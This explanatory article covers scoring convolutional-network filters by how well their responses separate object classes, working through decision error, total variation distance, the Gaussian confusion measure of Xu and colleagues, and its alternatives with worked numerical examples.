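# Scoring convolutional filters by how well their responses separate object classes

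## What does it mean to score a filter by class separation?

A convolutional neural network classifies images using layers of small pattern detectors called filters. A class-separation score measures how much one filter's responses to images of one class, such as dogs, differ from its responses to all other images. The score is good if the filter responds strongly to nearly every dog and weakly to nearly everything else, and poor if its responses to dogs and non-dogs are mixed together. A computer can calculate the score from a trained network and a set of images with known classes, so nobody has to look at the images that activate the filter.

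### From an image to one response

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each pixel, for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a much smaller grid of numbers, called weights, which are learned during training. A filter 5 pixels wide and 5 high has 75 weights (5 × 5 × 3) and usually one added constant. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and any constant. Then it shifts the filter and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The sums form a grid called the feature map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. On an image of 32 × 32 pixels, a 5 × 5 filter that moves one pixel at a time fits in 28 × 28 positions, so its feature map holds 784 numbers.

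Filters in later layers do the same arithmetic on the previous layer's feature maps instead of on pixels. This is how a filter deep in the network can come to respond to something as complicated as a dog's head. Researchers also call a filter a unit, a channel or a neuron.

Two further steps usually follow the convolution. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(x, 0), which replaces every negative number in the map with zero. Pooling shrinks the map by replacing each small block of numbers with its largest value (maximum pooling) or its mean (average pooling). After these steps, a deep feature map is small and mostly zeros. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) studies a network that reduces an image of 227 × 227 pixels to a 6 × 6 grid for each of the 256 filters in its fifth convolutional layer. About 28%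 of the entries in those grids were above zero.

To score a filter, researchers pool once more, this time over the whole map. Agrawal and colleagues took the largest of the 36 numbers in each grid, so each image became a list of 256 responses, one per filter. In *Understanding convolutional neural networks via discriminant feature analysis*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) also took the maximum, using a network of the same design, but over the region of the image that contains a labelled object.

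Reducing a filter's responses to one number per image discards where in the picture the pattern was. Agrawal and colleagues measured the effect by training classifiers on the fifth layer with and without this last pooling step. With pooling, the mean average precision (a standard quality score with a maximum of 100) fell only from 65.6 to 62.5 for naming the objects in a picture, but from 47.6 to 25.4 for finding their positions. One number per image is therefore a fair summary as long as the task is to tell which class the image belongs to. The same filter can also seem to separate classes better under one kind of pooling than another, because maximum pooling gives a high value if the pattern occurs anywhere, while average pooling does so only if the pattern covers a good part of the picture.

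### Two histograms and a threshold

Suppose someone runs 100 images of dogs and 900 images of other things through a network and records one filter's response to each. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Response | Dogs (of 100) | Others (of 900) | Share of dogs | Share of others | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 540 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 1 to 2 | 15 | 225 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
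| 2 to 3 | 30 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 to 4 | 50 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two columns of shares are histograms that estimate class-conditional distributions. The first estimates the distribution of the filter's responses over all dog images, and the second estimates it over all other images. This is a one-versus-rest comparison because every image that isn't a dog goes into a single group. With twenty classes, the same filter has twenty such pairs of histograms, one for each target class.

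We can use the filter as a crude dog detector by choosing a threshold and calling every image with a response above it a dog. With the threshold at 2, the detector misses 20 of the 100 dogs, a false-negative rate of 0.20. It also wrongly accepts 135 of the 900 other images, a false-positive rate of 0.15. The sum of the two rates, 0.35, is the decision error, Q. Lowering the threshold to 1 detects more dogs but wrongly accepts far more of the other images, and Q rises to 0.45. Raising it to 3 gives a Q of 0.55.

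Q adds two rates, each computed within its own group, so unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't depend on how many of the images show dogs. At the threshold of 2, the detector classifies 845 of the 1,000 images correctly, or 84.5%. Answering "not a dog" every time would be 90% accurate, but it would have a Q of 1 because it misses every dog.

### Overlap and total variation distance

The last column of the table adds up to 0.35, the same as the lowest Q. This is no accident of the numbers. Write f(x) for the share of dogs with response x and g(x) for the share of other images with that response. A decision rule has to assign either "dog" or "not dog" to every possible x. If it assigns "dog", the other images at x become false positives and add g(x) to the total error. If it assigns "not dog", the dogs at x become false negatives and add f(x). Each x therefore costs at least the smaller of the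 two, and the best possible rule pays exactly that everywhere:

smallest total error = ∫ min{f(x), g(x)} dx

The integral is the area that lies under both curves at once, the overlap of the two distributions.

Statisticians more often quote its complement, the total variation distance (TV). It is the largest difference, over all sets of responses A, between the share of dogs that fall in A and the share of other images that do. The difference is largest for the set where f is larger than g, which in the table means all responses above 2. That set holds 0.80 of the dogs and 0.15 of the rest, so the distance is 0.65. It is also the set that the best rule labels "dog". The rule's false-negative rate is one minus the share of dogs in the set, and its false-positive rate is the share of the rest in the set, so the two rates sum to 1 − TV. Nobel (2023), in *Total Variation Distance and Kullback-Liebler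 Divergence*, gives the general statement and an equivalent formula, half the area between the two curves. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical and the filter carries no information about the class. At a distance of 1 the distributions do not overlap, and only then can a rule avoid all errors, as a lemma in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) implies.

This result covers every rule, including those that need more than one threshold. Xu and colleagues found a filter that responds to the ears of cats, dogs and horses, with a different range of responses for each animal. One animal's range must lie between the other two, so picking it out requires both a lower and an upper limit. With a single threshold, where either side may count as the target class, the smallest total error is one minus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which Nobel defines as the largest gap between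 the two cumulative distributions. This distance never exceeds the total variation distance, so a single threshold can understate how well a filter separates the classes but cannot overstate it.

To measure the overlap from real responses, researchers either sort the responses into bins, as in the table, or fit a smooth curve to each group. Comparing the raw lists would make almost every filter seem to separate the classes perfectly, because hardly any positive response recurs exactly. In a similar example from Nobel's slides, the suitably scaled sum of n coin flips gets closer to a normal curve as n grows, yet its total variation distance from that curve stays at exactly 1 because the sum can take only finitely many values. Very narrow bins cause the same problem as raw lists, and very wide ones hide real differences. The Gaussian confusion measure of Xu and colleagues uses fitted curves.

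### Why researchers wanted a number

The older way to find out what a filter responds to is to look at the images that activate it most, often nine of them. Xu and colleagues accept that this works for a single filter but argue that the workload makes it infeasible in large networks. CaffeNet, the main network they study, is small by later standards, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters in its five convolutional layers, or 1,376 in all. At nine images per filter, one person could get through the 2,304 images for the fifth layer in a day or two. Going by the block sizes in *DCT-Conv* (2020), the main path of ResNet-50, a widely used network with fifty layers, contains 22,720 filters, and the four extra convolutions on its shortcut connections bring the total to 26,560. Inspecting them all would mean looking at close to 240,000 images, and the work would start again after each retraining.

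Two CaffeNet filters illustrate the kind of visual inspection that a number could replace. For one filter, all nine top-activating images show dogs, and the curves for dogs and non-dogs barely overlap. Xu and colleagues matched the other filter with the class "dining table", but none of its nine top images shows a dining table, and its two curves overlap heavily. In both cases, the curves are consistent with what the top images show.

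Agrawal and colleagues point out that if the ten images that activate a filter most strongly all show cats, one still doesn't know how the filter responds to other cats. It may not respond to most of them. A score that uses every image in the collection includes its responses to those cats too.

Researchers can also use the scores to rank a layer's filters and work through them in order. They may use the ranking to choose which filters to ablate (switch off to see how the network's output changes) or prune (remove permanently to make the network smaller).

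### Grandmother cells and the face neuron

The ideal behind these scores, a unit that responds to only one thing, comes from neuroscience. Around 1969 the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin told his students a comic story about brain cells that respond only to one's mother, and "grandmother cell" came to mean a neuron that represents one specific, complex thing. For decades people mostly mentioned the idea as an absurdity. In the rival view, the brain represents a grandmother by a pattern of activity across many cells, none of them specific to her.

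Agrawal and colleagues tested artificial networks for grandmother-cell filters using average precision, which measures how well a filter's responses rank the images. By their definition, a grandmother-cell filter for cats fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else, so its two histograms would have zero overlap.

The best-known early candidate came from Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), they trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos. The network's only task was to reconstruct its input from a sparse internal code. It was not convolutional in the strict sense, since each position in the image had its own weights. After training, the team ran 37,000 test images through the network, 13,026 of them faces and the rest random objects. For each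 neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest response and kept the best accuracy for separating faces from other images.

The best neuron distinguished faces from other objects with 81.7% accuracy. Its histograms show two humps, with most faces above a response of zero and most other images below it. Answering "no face" every time would have given 64.8%, so the gain is about 17 percentage points. The team picked both the neuron and its threshold on the same test images they used to measure its accuracy, which inflates the result, but they chose their comparison figures in the same way. The best neuron in an untrained copy of the network reached 67.0%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters reached 74.0%. When the team removed the frames with detectable faces from the training data, the best neuron dropped to 72.5%, so training on faces evidently produced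 the detector.

It was still far from a grandmother cell. An accuracy of 81.7% on 37,000 images means about 6,800 mistakes. A perfect detector would have a decision error Q of zero. Here Q would be 0.52 if all the mistakes were missed faces and 0.28 if all were false alarms, and the true value lies between the two.

### Where the labels come from

Le and colleagues trained their network without labels, but to find the face neuron they needed a test set in which people had already gathered 13,026 faces. Every score in this family likewise depends on images that people have sorted into classes. Xu and colleagues describe their measure as working "without human intervention", which is true in the sense that nobody looks at the filters. People did have to label the images, but only once, since the same labels serve for any number of filters and networks. These scores can only test a filter against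 classes that somebody chose to label, and a filter that responds to the colour green will do badly on all of them.

Most of the labels come from a few public collections. PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes), which both Agrawal's group and Xu's used, has 20 everyday classes such as dog, bus and bottle. Its 2007 edition has about 5,000 training images and 5,000 test images, and people drew about 13,000 boxes around the objects in the training images. These boxes let researchers measure a filter's response to an object while leaving out most of the background. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. ImageNet had about 14 million images in 22,000 categories by 2011, though most networks train on a selection of 1,000 categories.

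A filter's score depends on the image collection, which determines which other images a class must be separated from. A filter that responds to any dog can separate the class "dog" in PASCAL VOC very well. The 1,000-class version of ImageNet has separate classes for more than a hundred dog breeds, so in a test for beagles the same filter would produce false positives on all the other breeds.

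## How does the Gaussian confusion measure work?

Xu and colleagues designed the Gaussian confusion measure (GCM) to find filters that detect a single class. It combines the decision error Q, which they calculate from two fitted bell curves instead of histograms, with the filter's mean response to the class. The lower the error and the higher the mean response, the lower the GCM. A good detector should therefore score close to 0, while a filter with average error and average mean response scores 1.

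### Collecting the responses

The network in the study is Fast R-CNN, an object detector that Ross Girshick published in 2015. A detector has to both find and name the objects in an image, so it classifies many rectangular regions of it. To save time, Fast R-CNN runs the convolutional layers once over the whole image and then cuts each region out of the feature maps. A pooling step reduces each cut-out to a small grid of fixed size, and the last layers classify that grid.

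Xu and colleagues used CaffeNet for the convolutional layers. They analysed it after it had been trained on ImageNet and then as a detector for 40,000 steps. They switched off the part of Fast R-CNN that adjusts the edges of each predicted box, to study only the filters. They also ended the network at the region-pooling step, which they set to output the maximum response of each of the 256 fifth-layer filters in each region.

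Every region contains a labelled object, so the measure compares dogs with objects from the other 19 PASCAL VOC classes, never with empty background. A filter that responds to both dogs and bare grass can still score well if the other objects rarely stand on grass. Image content outside a box can also affect the responses inside it, because each position in a fifth-layer feature map depends on a large patch of the image, and near the edge of the box that patch extends beyond it.

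### Fitting a curve to each group

Take one filter and one class c. Let F(i) be the filter's response to region i, N₀ the number of regions that show class c, and N₁ the number that show something else. The first step is to calculate the mean and standard deviation of each group:

m₀ = (1/N₀) Σ F(i), summed over the regions in class c

σ₀ = √( (1/N₀) Σ [F(i) − m₀]² ), summed over the same regions

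m₁ = (1/N₁) Σ F(i), summed over all other regions

σ₁ = √( (1/N₁) Σ [F(i) − m₁]² ), summed over all other regions

The subscript 0 marks the target class and 1 marks the rest, which is the opposite of what many readers will expect.

These four numbers replace the two histograms. For each group, the method assumes a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the symmetrical bell curve with the formula

N(x; m, σ) = exp(−(x − m)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

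Xu and colleagues state that this curve approximates the responses well. That assumption needs checking, because a normal curve always extends below zero, while a filter followed by a ReLU never gives a negative response.

The calculation takes little compute because the network has to process the images only once, even though 256 filters and 20 classes give 5,120 pairs of curves. For each filter and class, a program can keep running totals of the number of regions, their responses and the squares of those responses. Subtracting one class's totals from the totals for all regions leaves the totals for the other classes, which are enough to compute their mean and standard deviation.

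Common classes count for more in the rest because its regions are pooled rather than averaged by class. If half of the regions without dogs show people, the filter's responses to people have half the weight in m₁ for the class "dog".

### The threshold and the decision error

The next step is to choose the threshold t above which a region counts as the target class. Xu and colleagues put it halfway between the two means:

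t = (m₀ + m₁) / 2

The decision error is the area of the class curve below the threshold plus the area of the other curve above it:

Q(t, c) = ∫ N(x; m₀, σ₀) dx from −∞ to t + ∫ N(x; m₁, σ₁) dx from t to ∞

The first integral is the false-negative rate and the second is the false-positive rate. Both are tail areas of a normal curve, which any statistics program can look up. Write Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations from its mean (a negative z means below the mean). With the threshold at the midpoint, the formula becomes

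Q = Φ(−(m₀ − m₁) / (2σ₀)) + Φ(−(m₀ − m₁) / (2σ₁))

Q therefore depends only on the gap between the means, measured once in units of each group's deviation.

Suppose filter A, an invented example, responds to dogs with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and to everything else with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The threshold for the class "dog" is (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5. This is 0.75 standard deviations below the dog mean, so the false-negative rate, the fraction of dogs the filter misses, is Φ(−0.75) = 0.227. It is also one standard deviation above the mean for other objects, so the false-positive rate, the fraction of those objects it wrongly accepts, is Φ(−1) = 0.159. Q is the sum of the unrounded rates, 0.385.

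### Choosing the class

Nobody tells the program which class a filter detects. It calculates Q for all 20 classes and takes the class with the lowest value:

c* = the class c for which Q(t, c) is smallest

Suppose filter A has a Q of 0.385 for dogs, 0.58 for cats and 1.37 for buses, with the other classes in between. The method then treats the filter as a dog filter and does not use the other Q values.

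Taking the best of 20 results makes every filter look slightly better than it is. A filter that carries no information about any class should have a Q of 1 for each class. But if its responses have the same spread in every class, chance differences between the class means would typically bring its lowest Q down to about 0.92 with 100 regions per class, or about 0.98 with 1,000. The effect is small unless some classes have few examples.

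A more serious limitation is that a low Q does not show that the filter responds to only one class. If a variant of filter A responded to cats exactly as it does to dogs, and cats made up 5% of the regions without dogs, including them would raise the mean of the rest from 3 to 3.15 and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.66. Q would rise only from 0.385 to 0.434, because cats are a small part of the rest.

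### From Q to the GCM

The last step compares the filter with the other filters in its layer:

GCM = [Q / average Q in the layer] ÷ [m₀ / average m₀ in the layer]

Here Q and m₀ are the filter's values for its chosen class c*. If the average Q in filter A's layer is 0.7 and the average class mean is 4, filter A's normalised error is 0.385 / 0.7 = 0.55 and its normalised mean response is 6 / 4 = 1.5. Its GCM is then 0.55 / 1.5 ≈ 0.37.

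The published formula can be read in two ways, because it doesn't specify which class the averages refer to. In one reading, each filter contributes the values for its own best class. The two averages are then the same for every filter in the layer, so the GCM is Q / m₀ times a constant. In the example, this constant is 4 / 0.7 = 5.7. The normalisation therefore changes only the units, not the order of the filters within the layer.

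Alternatively, the averages could cover all filters' responses to the examined filter's class, so that filter A's error on dogs is compared with the other filters' errors on dogs. Most filters aren't dog detectors, so the average Q would be higher than 0.7 and the average mean response lower than 4. With averages of 0.9 and 3, for example, filter A would have a GCM of 0.21 instead of 0.37. Filters for an easy class would also lose some of their advantage over filters for a hard one. Xu and colleagues write that in practice they rank the filters separately for each class before they study groups of filters with a second score, the cluster purity measure. Ranking by class fits this second reading better, but the instruction to take each filter's best class fits the first.

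The paper includes the mean response on the grounds that objects of the same class resemble one another, so a filter specialised in that class should respond strongly to all of them. But detecting a class depends on how strong the response is compared with the response to other objects. Q already includes that comparison, so the second factor adds only the absolute strength.

It can also hide poor separation, because doubling the mean response improves the GCM as much as halving the error. For example, a filter might have a mean response of 12 to its best class and 10 to everything else, with a deviation of 3.4 in both groups. It responds strongly to nearly all objects, and its Q of 0.77 isn't far from 1, the value for a filter with no information. In filter A's layer, its GCM would be (0.77 / 0.7) ÷ (12 / 4) = 0.37, the same as filter A's.

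### Is the midpoint a good threshold?

The best rule follows whichever curve is higher, so the best threshold lies where the two curves cross. If both groups have the same deviation, the curves cross exactly at the midpoint. If the deviations differ, the crossing points are the solutions of

(x − m₁)² / (2σ₁²) − (x − m₀)² / (2σ₀²) = ln(σ₀ / σ₁)

For filter A, the solutions are x = 4.57 and x = −6.28. Almost no responses lie below −6.28, so 4.57 is the best threshold. Moving the threshold there from the midpoint, 4.5, lowers Q only from 0.3853 to 0.3849.

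The loss grows when one group is much more spread out than the other. This can easily happen with a specialised filter, which may respond with nearly the same weak value to all other objects but with a wide range of values to its own class. Suppose the class has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, and the other objects have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With the threshold at the midpoint, 4, the filter misses a quarter of the class and accepts almost nothing else, so Q is 0.253. A threshold of 3.07 would lower Q to 0.181.

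An error of this size can reverse a ranking. A filter with means of 6 and 3 and a deviation of 1.25 in both groups has a Q of 0.230, and no other threshold could improve it. With midpoint thresholds, it ranks above the specialised filter, which has a Q of 0.253. With the best threshold for each, the specialised filter's Q falls to 0.181 and it ranks higher. Both filters have the same class mean, so the GCM also puts them in the wrong order when it uses the midpoint. A program could avoid this by solving the equation above for every filter and class, with little extra computation. Xu and colleagues say only that the midpoint is the typical choice.

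### Filters that a class suppresses

A filter can also carry information about a class by responding less to it than to anything else. If filter A's two groups are exchanged, dogs have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the rest has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The curves overlap as much as before, and their total variation distance is still 0.615. But the method always counts responses above the threshold as dogs, so it misses 84% of the dogs and accepts 77% of everything else, which gives a Q of 1.61.

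This happens whenever the class mean is lower than the mean of the rest. Both terms in the formula for Q are then above one half, so Q is above 1. Such a class can never be the filter's chosen class, because the class with the highest mean response always has a Q of at most 1, since its mean can't be lower than that of the other regions taken together. The method would assign the reversed filter A to whichever class excites it most, perhaps with a mediocre score, and the result would not include the information about dogs.

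If a researcher chooses dogs as the class in advance and ranks the filters for it, the reversed filter ranks near the bottom. With the same layer averages as before, its GCM is 3.08, more than eight times filter A's. Yet the next layer can use both filters equally well, because it can give the reversed filter a negative weight, so that a weak response counts as evidence for a dog.

Replacing Q with 2 − Q whenever Q is above 1 fixes this by letting either side of the threshold stand for the class. The reversed filter would then get 0.385, like filter A. Xu and colleagues had good reason not to do this, since they were looking for artificial grandmother cells, which fire when their object is present. But leaving it out is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which filters carry information about a class, for instance before pruning.

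### The effect of scale

The size of a filter's responses is partly arbitrary. If we double a filter's weights and its added constant, every number in its feature map doubles. The responses are still doubled after the ReLU, because max(2x, 0) is twice max(x, 0), and after maximum pooling. If we then halve the weights that the next layer applies to these responses, that layer computes the same sums as before, so the network gives the same output for every image.

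Filter A's responses to dogs now have a mean of 12 and a deviation of 4, and its responses to the rest have a mean of 6 and a deviation of 3. The threshold moves from 4.5 to 9. Each distance and each deviation has doubled, so both error rates are unchanged and Q is still 0.385. But the normalised mean response has nearly doubled, and the GCM falls from 0.37 to 0.18.

The same holds for any positive factor. In the table below, the layer has 256 filters, and the average class mean includes the change in filter A. The last row repeats the unselective filter from above.

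| Filter | Class mean (deviation) | Rest mean (deviation) | Q | GCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 6 (2) | 3 (1.5) | 0.385 | 0.37 |
| Filter A, output doubled | 12 (4) | 6 (3) | 0.385 | 0.18 |
| Filter A, output times 10 | 60 (20) | 30 (15) | 0.385 | 0.04 |
| Filter A, output divided by 10 | 0.6 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.15) | 0.385 | 3.65 |
| Strong but unselective filter | 12 (3.4) | 10 (3.4) | 0.77 | 0.37 |

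The networks in the first four rows behave identically, yet filter A's score ranges from 0.04, which would indicate an excellent detector, to 3.65, which would indicate a very poor one. Multiplying filter A's output by 10 also raises the layer's average class mean from 4 to 4.21, which makes every other filter's GCM about 5% worse even though those filters haven't changed.

Dividing by the layer average makes it possible to compare layers whose responses differ in general size. If the outputs of all the filters in a layer double, the average doubles too and every score stays the same. But the division doesn't correct for differences in response size between filters in the same layer, and those are the filters researchers want to rank.

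Training usually includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among equivalent versions of a filter, this penalty is lowest when the weights going into the filter and the weights that the next layer applies to its output have the same sum of squares. A trained filter therefore tends towards a particular scale, and real networks are unlikely to contain filters as extreme as those in the table. But this scale depends on the sizes of the weights on both sides, not directly on how well the filter separates one class from the rest. To score separation alone, one can rank the filters by Q and leave out the mean response.

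### The published scores

The article gives GCM values for only three filters, 132, 178 and 205, which score 0.05, 0.9 and 0.17 respectively. These values accompany a chart of the decision errors and mean responses of all 256 filters in CaffeNet's fifth layer. Xu and colleagues write that only these three filters in the chart combine a high mean response with a low error, and that the GCM "successfully picks them out".

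The middle value, 0.9, doesn't fit, because low scores are supposed to be good and that is barely better than the score of a filter with average error and average response. In filter A's layer, a filter with the average mean response of 4 would need a Q of 0.63 to score 0.9, and few people would call that a good detector. A filter with low error can also score 0.9 if its mean response is weak, for example with half the average error and 56% of the average response, but the article describes all three filters as having high responses. The number may be a misprint for 0.09, which would fit well between the other two, but both the typeset article and its web version have 0.9, and neither explains it.

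It is also unclear which class the three scores refer to. By definition, the GCM uses each filter's best class, but according to the caption of a later chart, the first chart shows the errors and mean responses for the class "person" throughout. If the scores are also for "person", they measure how well each filter separates that class, which may not be its best one.

Xu and colleagues later sort all 256 filters into types. They list 28 as detectors of one class, 36 as "shared and distinctive", 28 as "shared and not distinctive" and the remaining 164 as "other". A shared filter responds to several classes, and a distinctive one also separates those classes. Of the three filters with published scores, only filter 205 is on the list of one-class detectors. Filter 132, which has the best score, is on the "shared and distinctive" list, and filter 178 is on both shared lists, although the two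 types are mutually exclusive. The dog filter 142, the article's main example of a one-class detector, is on a shared list.

Some of this is expected from the formulas, since a filter that responds to two or three classes can have nearly as low a Q as one that responds to a single class. The lists must therefore rest on more than the GCM. The article gives no cut-off score for any of the types, so another researcher could not reproduce the lists from the scores alone.

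The evidence that the measure works is also thin. Xu and colleagues check it by showing the fitted curves for selected filters and the images that activate those filters most. They call it more thorough than average precision, the score Agrawal and colleagues used, arguing that the GCM models the statistics behind the responses instead of testing the filter on a dataset. But the GCM's means and deviations also come from a dataset. Fitting a curve can smooth out chance variation when there are few examples, but it is reliable only if the curve has the right shape. The article doesn't compare the two scores on the same filters or test whether the GCM gives a better ranking than Q alone.

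### Later use

The article by Xu and colleagues appeared in December 2018 in *APSIPA Transactions on Signal and Information Processing*, an open-access journal. A year earlier, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) had presented *Understanding CNN via deep features analysis*, on the same general subject, at a conference in Kuala Lumpur. The publisher lists 2,240 downloads of the journal article but doesn't date the count.

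Few, if any, other researchers appear to have used the measure. Web searches for its name, the article's title and its permanent identifier turn up no later paper that uses the GCM to score filters, though they can miss papers that mention a method only in passing, and a citation index might list a few. No other group appears to have published a well-known replication, and GCM values for other networks are hard to find.

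## Which other formulas compare two fitted Gaussians, and does the choice matter?

Seven common alternatives to the Gaussian confusion measure compare two normal curves using the same four numbers: m₀ and σ₀ for the target class, and m₁ and σ₁ for the rest. Most are older than deep networks. Several came to filter scoring from biology, where researchers use them to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of patients.

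All seven formulas avoid two weaknesses of the GCM. Multiplying a filter's responses by a positive constant doesn't change any of the scores. The scores also don't depend on which group has the higher mean, so a filter that a class suppresses can score as well as one that it excites. But the formulas differ, sometimes completely, in how much a difference in spread affects the score.

### Formulas that compare the means

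The simplest formula divides the gap between the means by the sum of the deviations:

absolute signal-to-noise ratio = |m₀ − m₁| / (σ₀ + σ₁)

For filter A, with means of 6 and 3 and deviations of 2 and 1.5, the ratio is 3 / 3.5 = 0.86. A threshold at 4.29 lies 0.86 deviations below the dog mean and 0.86 deviations above the mean of the rest, so the two error rates are equal. The decision error Q is then 0.391, close to the 0.385 at the midpoint. Ranking filters by this ratio therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Q when each filter's threshold is set where its two error rates are equal.

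The Fisher discriminant ratio uses squares instead:

Fisher discriminant ratio = (m₀ − m₁)² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

For filter A, the Fisher ratio is 9 / 6.25 = 1.44. If both groups have the same deviation, the Fisher ratio is twice the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so the two formulas rank filters identically. When the deviations differ, the rankings can differ too, because the Fisher ratio squares the deviations and so one very wide group lowers a filter's score more.

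The t statistic also needs the number of images in each group, N₀ and N₁:

t = |m₀ − m₁| / √(σ₀²/N₀ + σ₁²/N₁)

The t-statistic measures how certain we can be that the means differ at all, not how far apart the groups are. With 100 dogs and 900 other images, filter A has a t of 14.6. With ten times as many images of each kind, t rises to 46.0, although the curves overlap as much as before.

For a single class, every filter sees the same images, so this growth doesn't favour any of them. The group sizes still affect the ranking, because they determine how much each group's spread counts. With 100 dogs and 900 others, the variance for dogs (the square of the deviation) has nine times the weight of the variance for the rest. Swapping the means and deviations of filter A's two groups, so that dogs have the lower mean and the smaller deviation, raises t from 14.6 to 18.3, even though the overlap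 stays the same. With 1,000 equally common classes, the spread of the rest has almost no effect on t.

### Symmetric divergence

The three formulas above give a score of zero whenever the means are equal. Symmetric divergence adds a reward for unequal spread:

symmetric divergence = ½ (σ₀²/σ₁² + σ₁²/σ₀²) + ½ (m₀ − m₁)² / (σ₀² + σ₁²) − 1

The second term is half the Fisher ratio. The first term reaches its minimum of 1 when the deviations are equal, and the final −1 cancels it, so the score is zero only if the two curves are identical. Liu, Wentzlaff and Kung (2020), in *Rethinking Class-Discrimination Based CNN Channel Pruning*, applied this score to filters, reasoning that a class is easier to distinguish if one group's responses are much more concentrated than the other's.

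A difference in spread can increase the symmetric divergence without limit. A filter whose classes have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 has a symmetric divergence of 49 and a total variation distance of 0.80. A filter with equal deviations and means four deviations apart separates the classes better, with a total variation distance of 0.95, but its symmetric divergence is only 4.

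Liu and colleagues mention that two earlier sources write the formula's second term differently. The symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity with a similar name, has the same first term for two normal curves, but its second term is ½ (m₀ − m₁)² (1/σ₀² + 1/σ₁²). This is always at least four times as large as the second term in Liu and colleagues' version, so it gives a difference in means much more weight. Filter A scores 0.89 with their version and 3.30 with the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence.

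### Three distances based on one overlap

The Bhattacharyya, Hellinger and Jeffries-Matusita distances all start from the same measure of overlap, the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = ∫ √(f(x) g(x)) dx

Here f and g are the curves for the class and the rest. The coefficient is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. For two normal curves, no integration is necessary, because BC = e^(−B), where B is the Bhattacharyya distance:

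B = ¼ (m₀ − m₁)² / (σ₀² + σ₁²) + ½ ln[(σ₀² + σ₁²) / (2σ₀σ₁)]

The first term is a quarter of the Fisher ratio. The second increases as the spreads become more unequal, as symmetric divergence does, but only with the logarithm of the ratio between the standard deviations. B is 0.81 for the filter with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1.

The other two distances are simple functions of B:

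Hellinger distance: H = √(1 − e^(−B))

Jeffries-Matusita distance: JM = 2(1 − e^(−B))

*CoSeP* (Levin and Singer, 2025), a method for pruning networks, uses this form of the Jeffries-Matusita distance, which runs from 0 to 2. Some authors take its square root.

JM is exactly 2H², and both H and JM rise whenever B rises, so all three rank filters for a single class in the same order. The spacing between scores differs, though. As B doubles from 3 to 6, JM rises only from 1.90 to 1.995, so two very good filters can have nearly equal JM scores even when their B scores are far apart.

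These distances also bound the total variation distance (TV). At every x, the smaller of f(x) and g(x) is at most √(f(x) g(x)), so the ordinary overlap is at most BC and TV is at least 1 − BC. TV is also at most √(1 − BC²), by a second standard inequality. For filter A, the bounds are 0.32 and 0.73, and the true value is 0.615.

The limits are wide enough that JM and TV can rank filters differently when their scores are close. A filter whose two Gaussians have equal standard deviations and means 1.35 standard deviations apart has a JM of 0.41 and a TV of 0.50. A filter whose Gaussians have equal means and standard deviations of 3 and 1 has a higher JM, 0.45, but a lower TV, 0.48.

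### Why the formulas disagree about filters A and B

That last filter (B) has the same mean response to dogs as to everything else, but its standard deviation is 3 for dogs and 1 for the rest. Dogs tend to produce unusually strong or weak responses, while other objects produce responses near the mean.

| Score | Filter A | Filter B | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute signal-to-noise ratio | 0.86 | 0 | A |
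| Fisher discriminant ratio | 1.44 | 0 | A |
| t statistic (100 dogs, 900 others) | 14.6 | 0 | A |
| Symmetric divergence | 0.89 | 3.56 | B |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.38 | 0.26 | A |
| Hellinger distance | 0.56 | 0.47 | A |
| Jeffries-Matusita distance | 0.63 | 0.45 | A |
| Decision error Q at the midpoint (lower is better) | 0.385 | 1 | A |
| Total variation distance | 0.615 | 0.48 | A |

The first three formulas score filter B as worthless because they only measure differences between means. The midpoint threshold has the same problem. It lies on the shared mean, so it misses half of the dogs and accepts half of everything else, which gives a Q of 1.

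But filter B does carry information. The best rule is to answer "dog" whenever the response is more than 1.57 away from the mean in either direction. This catches 60% of the dogs and wrongly accepts 12% of the others, for a total error of 0.52. A single threshold at 1.57 above the mean catches only the dogs that produce strong responses, which gives a Q of 0.76. To apply the two-sided rule, the next layer of a network would need at least two filters, one for strong responses and one for weak ones.

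Symmetric divergence has the opposite flaw. It ranks filter B far ahead of filter A, although A separates the classes better. B scores 3.56 solely because its variances differ by a factor of nine, while A gets 0.17 from the difference in spread and 0.72 from the difference in means. The symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence would bring the scores closer, to 3.30 for A and 3.56 for B, but B would still rank first.

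Differences in spread still matter. Like the midpoint threshold, the Fisher ratio ranks the specialised filter, with means of 6 and 2 and deviations of 3 and 0.5, below the filter with means of 6 and 3 and deviations of 1.25. Their Fisher ratios are 1.73 and 2.88, yet the specialised filter has the higher total variation distance, 0.85 against 0.77. The Jeffries-Matusita distance ranks them correctly, with 1.26 for the specialised filter and 1.03 for the other.

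Of the seven, the Bhattacharyya family is the safest choice for ranking filters by how well their fitted curves separate, because it counts differences in both mean and spread and limits how much either can dominate. A more direct option is to find where the two fitted curves cross and calculate their total variation distance from a few tail areas, instead of using a substitute for it.

### From many classes to one number

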